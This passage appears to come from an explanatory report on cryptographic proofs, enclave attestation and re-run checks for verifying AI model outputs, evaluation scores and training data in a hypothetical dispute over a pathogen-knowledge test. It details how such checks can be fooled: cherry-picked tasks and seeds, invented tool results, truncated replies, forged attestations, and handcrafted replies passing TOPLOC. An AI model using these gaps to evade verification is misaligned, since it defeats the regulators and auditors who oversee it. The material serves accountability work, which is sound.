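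That comparison uses the time a model takes to read text, which is much shorter than the time it takes to write the same amount. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it writes a reply one token at a time. In Solberg's tests, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B read a 4,096-token prompt in 1.24 seconds, or about 3,300 tokens a second, but wrote only 27.5 tokens a second in a single conversation. A prover can read the finished reply in one pass, so its overhead would be smaller relative to the time the model took to write the reply.

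These figures matter to the engineer mainly because the company might cite them. The company could reasonably say that proving every answer would cost too much, but the price of graphics cards would be a much less convincing reason to refuse a regulator ten proofs. The engineering work would be a better excuse, because FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and the company would first have to make an integer version of its own model and adapt the prover to it.

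The company would get little help with this from Anthropic, which doesn't maintain FlashProve's published code and has announced no plan to deploy the system, although UA.News describes work on it as ongoing. In Clubic's *Anthropic développe un système pour prouver l’identité des modèles d’IA*, Anthropic describes FlashProve as intermediate progress that it is sharing so that others can examine and improve it. Anthropic had already publicly committed to developing a prototype of provable inference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

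### Which words a passing proof covers

Suppose the engineer has a 300-token reply in which the model explains how to grow a pathogen. FlashProve's default policy checks one token per request, the one that follows the text in the window. If she puts the question and the first 299 tokens in the window, the proof shows only that the 300th token is the integer model's highest-scoring next token. The first 299 are part of the input, so the proof doesn't rule out that she wrote them herself. A model that would refuse to start such an explanation might well continue one someone else had started.

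A model can answer a multiple-choice question with one token, a single letter, and many tests of dangerous knowledge use that format. If the regulator writes the question, the default policy covers the entire answer.

Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers also tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This makes sense because the prover has to run the model over the whole window anyway, which produces scores for the next token at every position. But a stored reply from ordinary inference will rarely match the integer model's top choice at every token.

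FlashProve therefore offers a looser policy that accepts some departures from the top choice. Ticong points out that whether a reply passes depends on the configured limits, and that a pass doesn't establish how the text was produced. For example, if a policy accepted any of the model's five highest-scoring tokens at each position, 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, different 100-token texts would pass. Many would be nonsense, but someone with access to the scores could pick tokens that lead to an alarming answer the model would almost never give by itself. A recipient would need to know the limits and, preferably, see some examples of false replies that those limits reject.

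Unlike Sable, FlashProve doesn't check where a reply ends. Solberg observes that a truncated reply still verifies as a shorter reply. A company could use this to leave out the dangerous second half of an answer that began harmlessly.

FlashProve also assumes deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its highest-scoring token. Most chat services add some randomness. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20 and complies once, deterministic decoding may produce only the refusal. The engineer's allegation could be true even though a FlashProve proof could not show it. Sable can prove an answer that includes random choices if the statement fixes the seed in advance. A regulator could then ask for proofs with 20 different seeds and count the refusals.

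The 1,024-token window holds roughly 750 English words, including any hidden instructions, the question and the reply. A commercial service's hidden instructions alone can exceed that, and a model that reasons at length before it answers may write thousands of tokens that the user never sees. Sable's limit of 16,384 tokens would fit many such exchanges. Longer texts take longer to prove per token because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable proves four separate texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but it needs 398 seconds for a single text of the same total length.

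### The integer version and the model customers use

Anthropic's researchers scored the 192 stored replies but did not run the full cryptographic check on them. None of the replies matched FlashProve's integer model throughout. Ticong describes this result as a compatibility problem between two ways of running a model, not as evidence that anyone had substituted another model.

A fairly small rate of mismatches can produce this result. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original differ on the top token at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about one in 1,100. The real chance may be higher, because mismatches aren't independent and a model's own replies are probably easier to predict than an encyclopedia.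 But longer replies would match less often, and replies that include random choices less often still.

The company can therefore respond to the engineer's proof by accepting that the integer version produced the dangerous answer but saying that it never served that version to anyone. The strength of this reply depends on how differently the two versions behave.

The original and integer versions of Qwen3-32B perform similarly on ordinary tests. Solberg found that they scored 81.8% and 80.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 93.9% and 92.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Anthropic published no comparable test for FlashProve's integer model, only the rates at which its top token differs.

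Another of Solberg's findings is more useful to the company. On the mathematics problems, the original model opened 92 of its 1,319 answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, while the integer version opened 527 that way. Rounding errors that moved the score by less than two points changed the style of a third of the answers. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request may also depend on the first few words of its answer, so the conversion could change its refusal rate much more than its exam score. Nobody appears to have measured this for either system. The example may also exaggerate the effect, since Solberg ran the models without their usual chat format, and the two styles may have been unusually close in probability.

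The company's argument is weaker if it compresses its own models, as many companies do to save money. Solberg tested two common 8-bit versions of Qwen3-32B. One began only 43 answers in the step-by-step style, while the other began 324. Top tokens differed from the original's at about 5% of positions for one version and 8% for the other, compared with about 18% for Sable's integer version. So a commercial model can differ noticeably from the one its developers tested, even when nobody has converted it for a proof.

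A regulator could settle much of this argument by sending the same dangerous requests to the integer version and the version the company sells, with the same hidden instructions and filters. If they refuse about equally often, it hardly matters that the proof concerns the integer version. If the integer version refuses far less often, the company has a real defence. The regulator should make this comparison whichever side produces the proof, because a company could also prove a harmless answer from an integer version that behaves better than the one it sells.

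The gap disappears if the company serves the integer version to its customers. Solberg wrote a program that does this. With 32 simultaneous conversations, it generated replies at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version, but took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. A company would also have to accept a somewhat less accurate model, so it would need a strong reason to switch.

### What a proof can give away

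Sable covers more of a conversation than FlashProve does, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights. A short calculation reproduces Solberg's estimate that about 19,000 proofs would give away the whole model. Take a column of 2²³ weights, or about 8.4 million, from which each proof opens 153 random groups of four encoded values:

1. Sable's code doubles the length of the column to 2²⁴ values, which form 2²² groups of four.
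2. Any half of these values are enough to recover the whole column.
3. Random openings sometimes repeat, so a collector needs about 2²² × ln 2, or 2.9 million, openings to see half of the groups.
4. At 153 openings per proof, that takes about 19,000 proofs.

A company that attached a Sable proof to every answer from a popular service could reveal its model within a day. A regulator with ten proofs would see less than 0.04% of such a column and could not reconstruct it. But the values it saw would still come from the company's secret weights, and the proofs also reveal some information about the intermediate results. An engineer who handed over a proof could not claim that it contained no confidential information.

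She could also expose other people. If a prover puts several conversations into one Sable batch, everyone who checks the proof can see all of their prompts. She should prove the dangerous answer alone, so that the proof doesn't reveal customers' requests.

The leak does no harm if the weights are already public. Anyone can then recompute Sable's commitment from the published model. But a regulator can usually download such a model and try the question directly, so the proof is less necessary. Solberg intends to add an outer proof, which would show in zero knowledge that a valid Sable proof exists. Only parts of it have been built.

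FlashProve does hide the weights, so it suits a closed model better. Neither system hides the conversation from the recipient, who needs both the question and the answer to check the proof. If the answer contains instructions for growing a pathogen, the regulator still has to store those instructions safely.

### A proposal for proving ordinary inference

Song, an independent researcher, proposes skipping the integer version. In FlashProve-Next, the server runs the model in its usual floating-point arithmetic and records intermediate results. A separate prover then checks a random sample of the operations, testing whether each recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, within an allowed rounding error. Because each check starts from recorded values, small errors don't accumulate across layers.

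If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A cheat who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would succeed with probability about 2⁻⁴¹. Song's default uses 315 checks, in three groups of 105.

The guarantee starts only at that threshold. By default, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass. Song acknowledges this and argues that it is acceptable for catching the usual commercial cheats. A provider that secretly uses a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong, so the checks would almost certainly catch it.

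An accusation about a particular answer needs a much stricter test. Changing just one token out of 300, such as "never" to "always", can reverse the meaning of a safety warning. Song's system can use a lower threshold, but the proving work rises quickly. A threshold of 10% needs 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work as the default, yet it would still allow 29 altered tokens in a 300-token reply. The engineer would do better with a method that checks every token, even if it proves only an integer version of the model.

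The evidence for FlashProve-Next is also early. Song tested the rounding limits on five models and found no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic, which suggests that honest floating-point inference can pass. The main complete proof is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it took 450 seconds of graphics-card time at a weaker setting with 153 checks. Song also reports a 1.49-second proof for a 30-billion-parameter model, but it covers only one part of the full statement and leaves the checked weights public. The argument that the newest version of the prover hides its secrets is incomplete. A regulator would have little reason to rely on the system until that argument is finished and other researchers have tested the system on a large model.

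## Proving an evaluation score or a fact about training

The engineer's allegation concerns a score on 100 tasks, but a proof of inference covers only one answer. To prove the score, someone has to prove that the model gave each answer, grade them, add up the results, and show that nobody chose the tasks to get that score. Claims about how the company trained its model are harder to prove, because training takes far more computation than a test.

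### Combining single proofs into a score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, presented what they call the first end-to-end demonstration of a verifiable evaluation, which is a test score published with evidence that a fixed model earned it on a fixed set of tasks. A zkSNARK is a short, non-interactive zero-knowledge proof. The scheme works as follows:

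1. The company converts its model into a form the proof system can handle and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and saves each question and answer.
3. It proves, for each question, that the model with the published hash gives that answer.
4. It publishes the score together with the proofs.
5. Later, anyone who receives an answer from the company's service can challenge the company to prove that the same model produces it.

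The simplest package in step 4 includes all the answers, so readers can recompute the score and measure things the company left out. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. But this package would be unsuitable for a test about pathogens, because it would publish the model's dangerous answers. The company can instead make one more proof, with the answers as part of its secret witness. This proof shows that all the individual proofs are valid and refer to the same weights, and that the total is the result of comparing the answers with the answer key. It reveals only the total. Making it takes extra computation, and the recipient has to examine the program that calculates the score.

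In 2024, the scheme worked only for very small models. South and colleagues tested it on eight models, starting with a linear regression with about 30 parameters, which took a tenth of a second to prove. The slowest was nanoGPT, a miniature language model with 250,000 parameters. One proof took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file of precomputed data. Each token needed its own proof, so 100 one-letter answers would have taken more than three days if proved one after another.

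FlashProve has since made the first four steps feasible for an integer version of a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's announcement, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), describes proofs of individual responses, so an evaluator would still have to combine them into a score. Combining them takes little computation compared with running the model.

The challenge in step 5 is still difficult. South and colleagues allow for small rounding differences between the served answer and the proved one, but none of the ordinary replies that Ticong describes fully matched FlashProve's integer model. An honest company that serves the ordinary version would therefore fail many challenges. A successful challenge also shows only that the company has a model that can produce the answer, not that this model produced it at the time. A long reply that matches word for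 word is much better evidence than a single letter B, which many other models would also have given.

If the company served the integer version, random challenges could catch it switching models. If it used a different model for 5% of its answers, and those answers always failed the check, sixty random challenges would detect the switch about 95% of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version is running as technically tractable, and notes that an auditor could use such a proof to determine whether third-party test results still apply to the model in use.

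### The cost of proving 62 out of 100

Nobody appears to have published a proof of a complete test on a model this large, but the speeds that Help Net Security reports for FlashProve can be used to estimate how long one would take. The table compares 100 short questions, each fitting with its answer in one 1,024-token window, with 100 agent tasks, in which the model uses tools to work through a long problem. Each agent task is assumed to take a million tokens.

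| Estimate | 100 short questions | 100 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 102,400 | 100 million |
| Proving time on one H100 | 16 minutes | 10.5 days |
| Size of the proofs | 1.9 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Checking time, one proof at a time | 28 minutes | 19 days |

The short test looks affordable. At $3 an hour for the H100, its 16 minutes cost about 80 cents, and the one-off weight commitment adds 39 minutes. The recipient could also check the proofs much faster than the table suggests. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds with 24 threads and 21 seconds with one, so a computer with enough memory could check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, and finish all 100 in about two minutes.

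The figures for agent tasks are much less reliable, because they assume that FlashProve's speed would hold far beyond its 1,024-token window. Splitting a long task into separate windows wouldn't work, because the model would lose access to its earlier steps.

Sable slows down on longer texts, so agent tasks might take it much longer. If the extra time that Solberg measured at 16,384 tokens grows with the square of the length, a single text of a million tokens would take more than eight days, compared with about four hours for the same number of tokens in short texts. This is a crude extrapolation to a text 60 times longer than any that Solberg measured. Agents also often summarise their work and start a fresh text, which would reduce the time. But for now, a regulator who wants a cryptographic proof of a score should ask for a test with short answers.

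The number of questions can also matter, because Sable's proofs leak the weights. Solberg considers about 20,000 proofs enough to reveal a closed model's weights. A hundred would be far too few, but a company that made a separate proof for each question in MMLU would produce about 14,000.

The proof would establish the score of the model's integer version. Infobae reports that Anthropic started from a four-bit version of Maverick that a third party had compressed, so the proved model is two conversions away from the one Meta trained. The small loss of accuracy that Solberg found after such a conversion couldn't turn a score of 31 into 62, but a change in how often the model refuses might.

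### What the statement has to fix

A proof of 62 out of 100 is only as informative as the description of the test. The statement needs to specify at least the following:

- *Tasks*: the exact list of 100, identified by a hash.
- *Prompts*: the full text the model receives for each task, including hidden instructions and worked examples.
- *Seeds*: the random numbers used to generate the answers, and the number of attempts allowed per task. A FlashProve test needs no seeds.
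- *Tools*: the programs the model can use, and what they returned.
- *Grader*: the program, person or model that marks the answers, with the answer key.

A proof of inference does not cover the tools that an agent uses. When an agent searches the web, a separate program runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads, and the proof treats those results as part of the input. A dishonest prover could invent a search result that contains the solution, and the proof would still be valid because the model really did produce its answer from that text. If the tool is a calculator or a code interpreter, the verifier can run it again and compare the outputs. A web search may give different results the next day, so the verifier would need a record of the original results from someone other than the prover.

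Grading can also require running a program. In the HumanEval test, the model writes code and a grader runs it. Readers can run the code themselves if the company publishes it. To keep the code hidden, the company has to prove that the model wrote the tokens in the right order, that the program ran correctly, and that its output was right. South and colleagues describe this as much harder than publishing the answers with their proofs.

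### Choosing the tasks after seeing the results

Suppose the company has 300 tasks and the model solves 93 of them, or 31%. Anyone who has seen the results can pick 62 of the successes and 38 of the failures, then use the model's genuine answers to produce a valid proof that it solves 62% of those 100 tasks.

The company could use the same trick. If the model solves 62% of the 300 problems, it has 186 successes and 114 failures, so the company could list 31 of the successes and 69 of the failures to support the published figure of 31%.

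Even when the list is fixed, a prover can cheat by choosing seeds. Keeping the best of three attempts at each task could more than double a score of 31. Choosing the best complete run raises the score much less, because if the tasks are independent, only about one run in six billion would reach 62 by luck. The verifier should require one seed for the whole test, or a rule that generates all the seeds from one number.

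Committing to the list of tasks early prevents cherry-picking only if the prover doesn't already know the results. Someone who has privately run all 300 tasks can pick 100 that give the result they want, commit to them, get a timestamp, and then run the "official" test. Fixing the list before training ends lets the company train the model on those tasks.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems through the order of its steps. The auditor first announces what kind of score it wants and which values are acceptable. The company then commits to the weights, and only after that does the auditor choose the test material. The company therefore can't choose the questions or adapt the model to them in advance.

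In the engineer's case, the regulator could wait for the weight commitment and then draw 100 of the 300 tasks at random. If the model solves 93 of the 300, the score will usually be between 24 and 38, and the chance of drawing 62 or more successes is less than one in 10¹⁵. At the same time, the regulator can supply the number that generates the seeds. If no regulator takes part, the prover can commit to the weights and the whole pool, then use a later public random number to select the tasks. A prover could still prepare several pools and reveal only the most convenient one, so the recipient should get the commitment before the draw.

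If the engineer's 62 and the company's 31 come from the same list of tasks, the choice of tasks can't explain the difference. So one of the most useful things the regulator could request is the hash of the task list used for the published figure. The regulator would still need evidence that the committed weights are the released ones.

### Tests that have to stay secret

An evaluator may want to keep a test secret because questions about pathogens can be dangerous in themselves, and because a company can train on any questions that become public. A zero-knowledge proof can use a commitment to the test, which keeps the questions hidden from readers.

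Readers learn almost nothing from a score if they know nothing about the test, which could be 100 copies of the same easy question. South and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest ways to make a private test informative. A company could use the same test for successive models and publish its hash each time, so that readers can at least compare the scores. It could also prove separate facts about the test, such as how many different questions it contains. Or a regulator could run the test and vouch for its quality.

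A test is much harder to hide from the prover, because the company has to run the model on the questions and so sees all of them in an ordinary proof of inference. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the test material is a public input that both sides know. A regulator can therefore use each secret question only once with a given company. The regulator could write 1,000 questions, commit to them with a Merkle tree, and reveal 100 unused ones at random for each audit. The questions would last for ten audits, and each time the company could check that they came from the original set.

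### Grading by another model

Written answers are expensive for experts to grade, so evaluators often use a language model instead. A complete proof of the score would then also have to cover the grader, including its weights, instructions and seeds. At FlashProve's speed, proving another 100 windows would add a manageable 16 minutes. Fitting the question, the answer and the grading instructions into 1,024 tokens might be harder.

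This proof would establish that the grading model passed 62 answers, not that 62 answers were right. If t is the share of answers that are really correct, s the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes, the measured score is

st + f(1 − t).

With t = 0.31 and s = 0.95, the measured score reaches 62% only if f is about 0.47, which means the grader passes nearly half of the wrong answers. If f is 0.10, the score is about 36%. Ordinary grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the engineer's figure, but a badly designed grader could.

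A person can check the grader without regrading every answer. The regulator could pick 20 of the 62 passed answers at random and have the company show them to an expert with the necessary clearance. If the true score were 31 and the grader had passed the other 31 answers by mistake, about half of the 20 would be wrong. The company would have to commit to all the answers before the regulator chose, or it could replace the bad ones.

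### Whether the score shows a danger

Even a fair, perfectly graded test may be a poor measure of harm. South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A model can answer 62 of 100 questions about growing pathogens without giving a beginner enough help to grow one. The 38 questions it missed might cover the hardest steps, or the main obstacle might be laboratory skill, which a written test doesn't measure. A low score can also be misleading, because someone who asks differently may get more help from the model.

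To judge the danger, the regulator would need to know what the tasks involve, how experts and beginners score on them, and how much a beginner could achieve with a search engine alone. A proof can make the score reliable enough for the discussion to move on to these questions.

### Audits of training data

Suppose a colleague alleges that the company trained its model on pathogen research that it had promised to exclude. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit, their system of 2024, for questions of this kind. It has two parts. In the training part, the company:

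1. commits to each training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order;
2. uses a public source of random numbers to decide the order in which the model sees the examples;
3. proves each step of training and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

In the audit, an outsider submits a program, such as one that searches for a copyrighted text. The company runs it on the committed data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof. The order in step 2 is random because a company that chose the order itself could use it to influence the model.

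In each step of training, the computer measures how wrong the model's answers are, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. These adjustments can be too small for the whole-number arithmetic that earlier proofs of inference used. Suppose a weight needs to rise by 0.0002 and the system stores weights in units of 1/4,096. The adjustment is 0.82 of a unit. Rounding down gives zero, so thousands of such adjustments would leave the weight unchanged.

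Waiwitlikhit and colleagues therefore round to the nearest unit. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, the prover shows that

2a + c = 2cb + r, with r at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 7/4, this gives 18 = 8 × 2 + 2, so b is 2. The better rounding improved accuracy by up to 11%. Smaller units also help but make proofs slower. Proving a training step on one image took 47.5 seconds with units of 1/4,096 and 328 seconds with units of 1/32,768. Checking either proof took about 10 milliseconds.

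The researchers estimate that an audit could cost as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a small film recommender. By comparison, they calculated that if several parties jointly trained a network of only eight layers while keeping their data hidden from each other, the parties might have to send 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

The ZkAudit experiments did not include a large language model. The image classifier had about 3.5 million parameters, while Maverick has more than 100,000 times as many. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against tampering with the data before the company commits to them.

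### Proving the training of larger models

Training is hard to prove mainly because the proof has to cover every step. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove each step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a training run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

Fine-tuning, or adjusting a finished language model, may be easier to prove than training one from scratch. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) describes VeriLoRA, a system for proving a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove one step for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a short run of 1,000 steps would take about three days, if someone could link the proofs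 of the separate steps. Such a proof might one day help with an allegation that a company had fine-tuned a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses. They don't prove any training steps, although the name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The usual measure of performance is the loss, the sum of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. They cite earlier work in which additional training on biomedical papers reduced the average loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A low loss on such text supports a company's claim that it specialised its model in biology, but doesn't show which papers the company used or whether it had permission to use them.

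Liang and colleagues also calculated their reported speeds by adding up separate timings of the main operations, run on artificial data of the right dimensions, rather than by timing a complete proof. They estimated some of the costs from measurements at other sizes. For 512 tokens, the totals were 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. FlashProve is a complete prover and is much faster per token on a model with 17 billion active parameters, so it is the better-supported system for proving test results.

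Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose verifying the full training of a leading model in its ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which is far more ambitious. The company would commit in advance to its data, starting weights and training procedure. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device the auditor trusts would record the traffic between the company's machines. Without this device, the company could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the company would have to prove it had carried them out correctly.

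For each operation it selects, the auditor would check 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. A change to 0.01% of the entries would go undetected 63% of the time, so the method is better suited to detecting a different training run than to detecting a small manipulation.

Most of the system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe is still a plan, and they state that its target values are "not yet measured". They report that making training exactly repeatable slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6% to 8.2%, and they measured some of the overhead from hashing. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates adjustments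 to the model's parameters, for a model with at least a million parameters. They say nobody has demonstrated one. Taken literally, this conflicts with the results for Kaizen and ZkAudit, although both of those systems used whole-number arithmetic.

The plan would also miss some of the training that matters most to the engineer. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which companies commonly use to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or mixture-of-experts models. Because the company has to publish hashes during training, the method doesn't work for existing models that were trained without them.

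### One file in the data, or nothing else

Proving that a document was in the committed training data is much easier than proving that nothing else was used. If the company has published the root of a Merkle tree over a billion documents, proving that one document is among them takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. An employee with lawful access to the document, its salt and those hashes could make this proof without the company's help. The company could still reply that it later filtered the document out or stopped training before reaching it, and only a proof of training would settle that.

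To prove that it used no pathogen research in training, the company would have to search every training document, and someone would have to define what counts as pathogen research. A search for exact copies would miss a version with one changed word. The company would also have to prove the training process starting from either random weights or a model whose own training data were known.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a check that needs less computation, in which a public classifier examines a random sample of the committed documents. This can show that forbidden material is rare, but not that it is absent. If the classifier finds nothing in 100,000 documents, the share it would flag is probably below 0.003%. A collection of ten billion documents could still contain nearly 300,000 that it would flag.

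If the company never committed to its data, the colleague may have to look for traces of it in the model itself. Liang and colleagues point out that an unusually low loss on a text is a common sign that a model has memorised it. An average loss of 0.1 per token means that the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 90%, which would be remarkable for an unpublished laboratory report. The colleague would have to rule out that the text appears elsewhere, and compare the loss with the loss on similar reports that the company could not have had. A high loss would be inconclusive, because a model doesn't memorise everything it was trained on.

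## Using secure hardware or a trusted re-run instead

A regulator could check whether the model really scores 62 without a zero-knowledge proof. The evidence could come from a chip that reports which software it ran, from someone who holds the weights and runs the model again, or from an evaluator who visits the company. These methods can work with the floating-point model that customers use instead of an integer version, but the recipient has to trust a chip maker or a person.

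### How attestation works

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off part of the machine called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading the data or altering the program. A remote user can't see whether the program is really running in an enclave, so the chip provides an attestation:

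1. The chip hashes the software as the enclave loads it. The result is called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a key that should never leave the hardware. The program can add data of its own, such as the hash of a model.
4. The verifier checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key.
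5. The verifier compares the measurement with the expected value.

The expected measurement has to come from a source other than the company. Otherwise the attestation shows only that the company ran some program of its own. If the source code is public, an expert can read it, build the program and compute the measurement. A matching measurement also doesn't show that the program works properly, because a grading program with a bug can match its expected measurement too.

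### A safety test inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run safety tests in an enclave when the company and the auditor don't trust each other. Both first check the enclave's attestation. The company then sends its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and encrypted grading program. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result, with an attestation that ties the result to hashes of the weights, the questions and the grading program. A public log stores the attestation.

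This design would suit a test about pathogens. The model's answers stay in the enclave. The company never sees the questions, unlike in an ordinary proof of inference, so the regulator could reuse them. The grading program also runs in the enclave, so it doesn't need its own proof.

Schnabl and colleagues also propose that the company serve its model to customers from an enclave. Each reply would come with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model's hash and the model's test result. A customer could show the reply and its attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. If the company had already adopted the system, the engineer could collect this evidence as an ordinary customer, without access to the weights.

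The prototype was slow, processing only 1.84 tokens a second. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics card. An ordinary graphics card running a less compressed version processed 202 tokens a second. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics card's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the graphics card with an ordinary processor and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave.

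At those rates, 100 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take more than 15 hours and cost about $6. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics cards that support enclaves, which would reduce the cost to about 60 cents. Proving answers from a far larger model with FlashProve would cost about 80 cents, plus the cost of the weight commitment. So for a short test, the enclave's main advantage is that it covers the grading and ordinary arithmetic, not that it costs less.

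The limited memory also affected the results. On MMLU, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4%, against 58.9% for the version on the graphics card, which also had room for longer texts. The company could object that the attested score isn't the score of the model it sells, much as it could with an integer version. To address this objection, the design has an enclave compress the original model and attest that the copy came from it, but this doesn't show that the copy behaves the same way. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the graphics cards with enclave support worked only one at a time, and the largest models need several.

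### What Google and Anthropic have built or proposed

Enclaves with graphics cards are a commercial product. In May 2025 Google announced "confidential" machines with NVIDIA H100 cards for its cloud service, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. A company or an auditor could presumably rent such machines for an attested test. The announcement concerns what Google's customers can run, and doesn't mean that Google attests its own models' answers.

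Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system for protecting model weights and customers' data. A small program called a loader decrypts the data and passes it to the chips that run the model. As the loader's machine starts up, a security chip measures each stage and reports a final hash. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only if the hash is correct. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them.

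Anthropic called this a sketch of early research. If Anthropic ran the key server, the checks would reassure Anthropic but give an outsider no evidence. The company said it was exploring versions in which other parties would validate the code and run their own key servers. A regulator that did this could learn which software had access to the weights, but linking a particular answer to those weights would take further work. The sketch relies on the computers' suppliers for physical security.

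### When the accused company owns the machine

In 2025, Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its attestation. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

Many users of attestation rent machines from a cloud company that has a reputation to protect and little reason to attack them. The engineer's employer, by contrast, has a strong motive to cheat and skilled staff, and if it owns the machine, it can tamper with the hardware in private for as long as it likes. If it could forge attestations, it could claim that the approved test had given 31 without running the test. The regulator couldn't detect the forgery by checking the signature, because the signature would be valid.

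As with a signed log, a result that damages the company would still be strong evidence. The regulator can rely on an attested result of 31 only to the extent that it knows who could access the machine.

The regulator could therefore insist on running the test on a machine in its own building or at an independent data centre. Large cloud companies may not count as independent, because several develop AI models or invest in companies that do. The regulator should also record in advance which chip it will accept, so the company can't substitute an attestation from a machine it has broken into.

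Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each recipient can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also makes the weights and questions more likely to leak, since breaking any one enclave is enough to expose them.

### Running the model again

If someone trustworthy has the weights, the simplest check is to run the same prompt again. But because of floating-point rounding, an honest second run often gives a different reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model. Although the model always output its highest-scoring token, the runs produced 80 different replies.

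A checker can avoid this problem by running the model once over the prompt and the original reply together and comparing the numbers it produces with traces of the original run. TOPLOC and DiFR work this way.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The record is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 300-token reply needs less than 3 kilobytes. The checker recomputes the values and allows for small differences. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the reply. In tests on three models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that the researchers tried, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed threshold misses smaller changes, such as some kinds of quantization (storing a model's numbers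 with fewer bits to save money).

TOPLOC also has a limitation that would matter in a dispute about one answer, because a record can pass the check even if the model never produced the reply. Someone could write a dangerous reply by hand, feed it through the genuine model and record the resulting values. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such records show only that a text and its internal values are consistent.

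Their main method, Token-DiFR, deals with this by using the seed. When a model chooses a token at random, a common procedure adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. Suppose that "never" has a score of 4.0 and "always" has 3.5, and that the seed produces 0.2 for "never" and 0.9 for "always". The totals are 4.2 and 4.4, so the model should choose "always". A checker with the same weights and seed can calculate these totals and measure how far the reported token falls short of the winner. For a token t, this gap is

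(ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t] + T × g[t]),

where t̂ is the checker's winner, ℓ is a token's score, g is the random number that the seed produces for it, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The gap is zero if the reply contains "always". It is 0.2 if the reply contains "never", which might be due to rounding if the checker saw such gaps in honest runs too. A token with a gap of 7 would be very hard to explain that way.

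In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched the checker's choice exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates honest runs from altered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Subtler changes were harder to detect. Detecting compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and a slight change of temperature was hard to detect on one model when the honest runs came from different types of graphics card.

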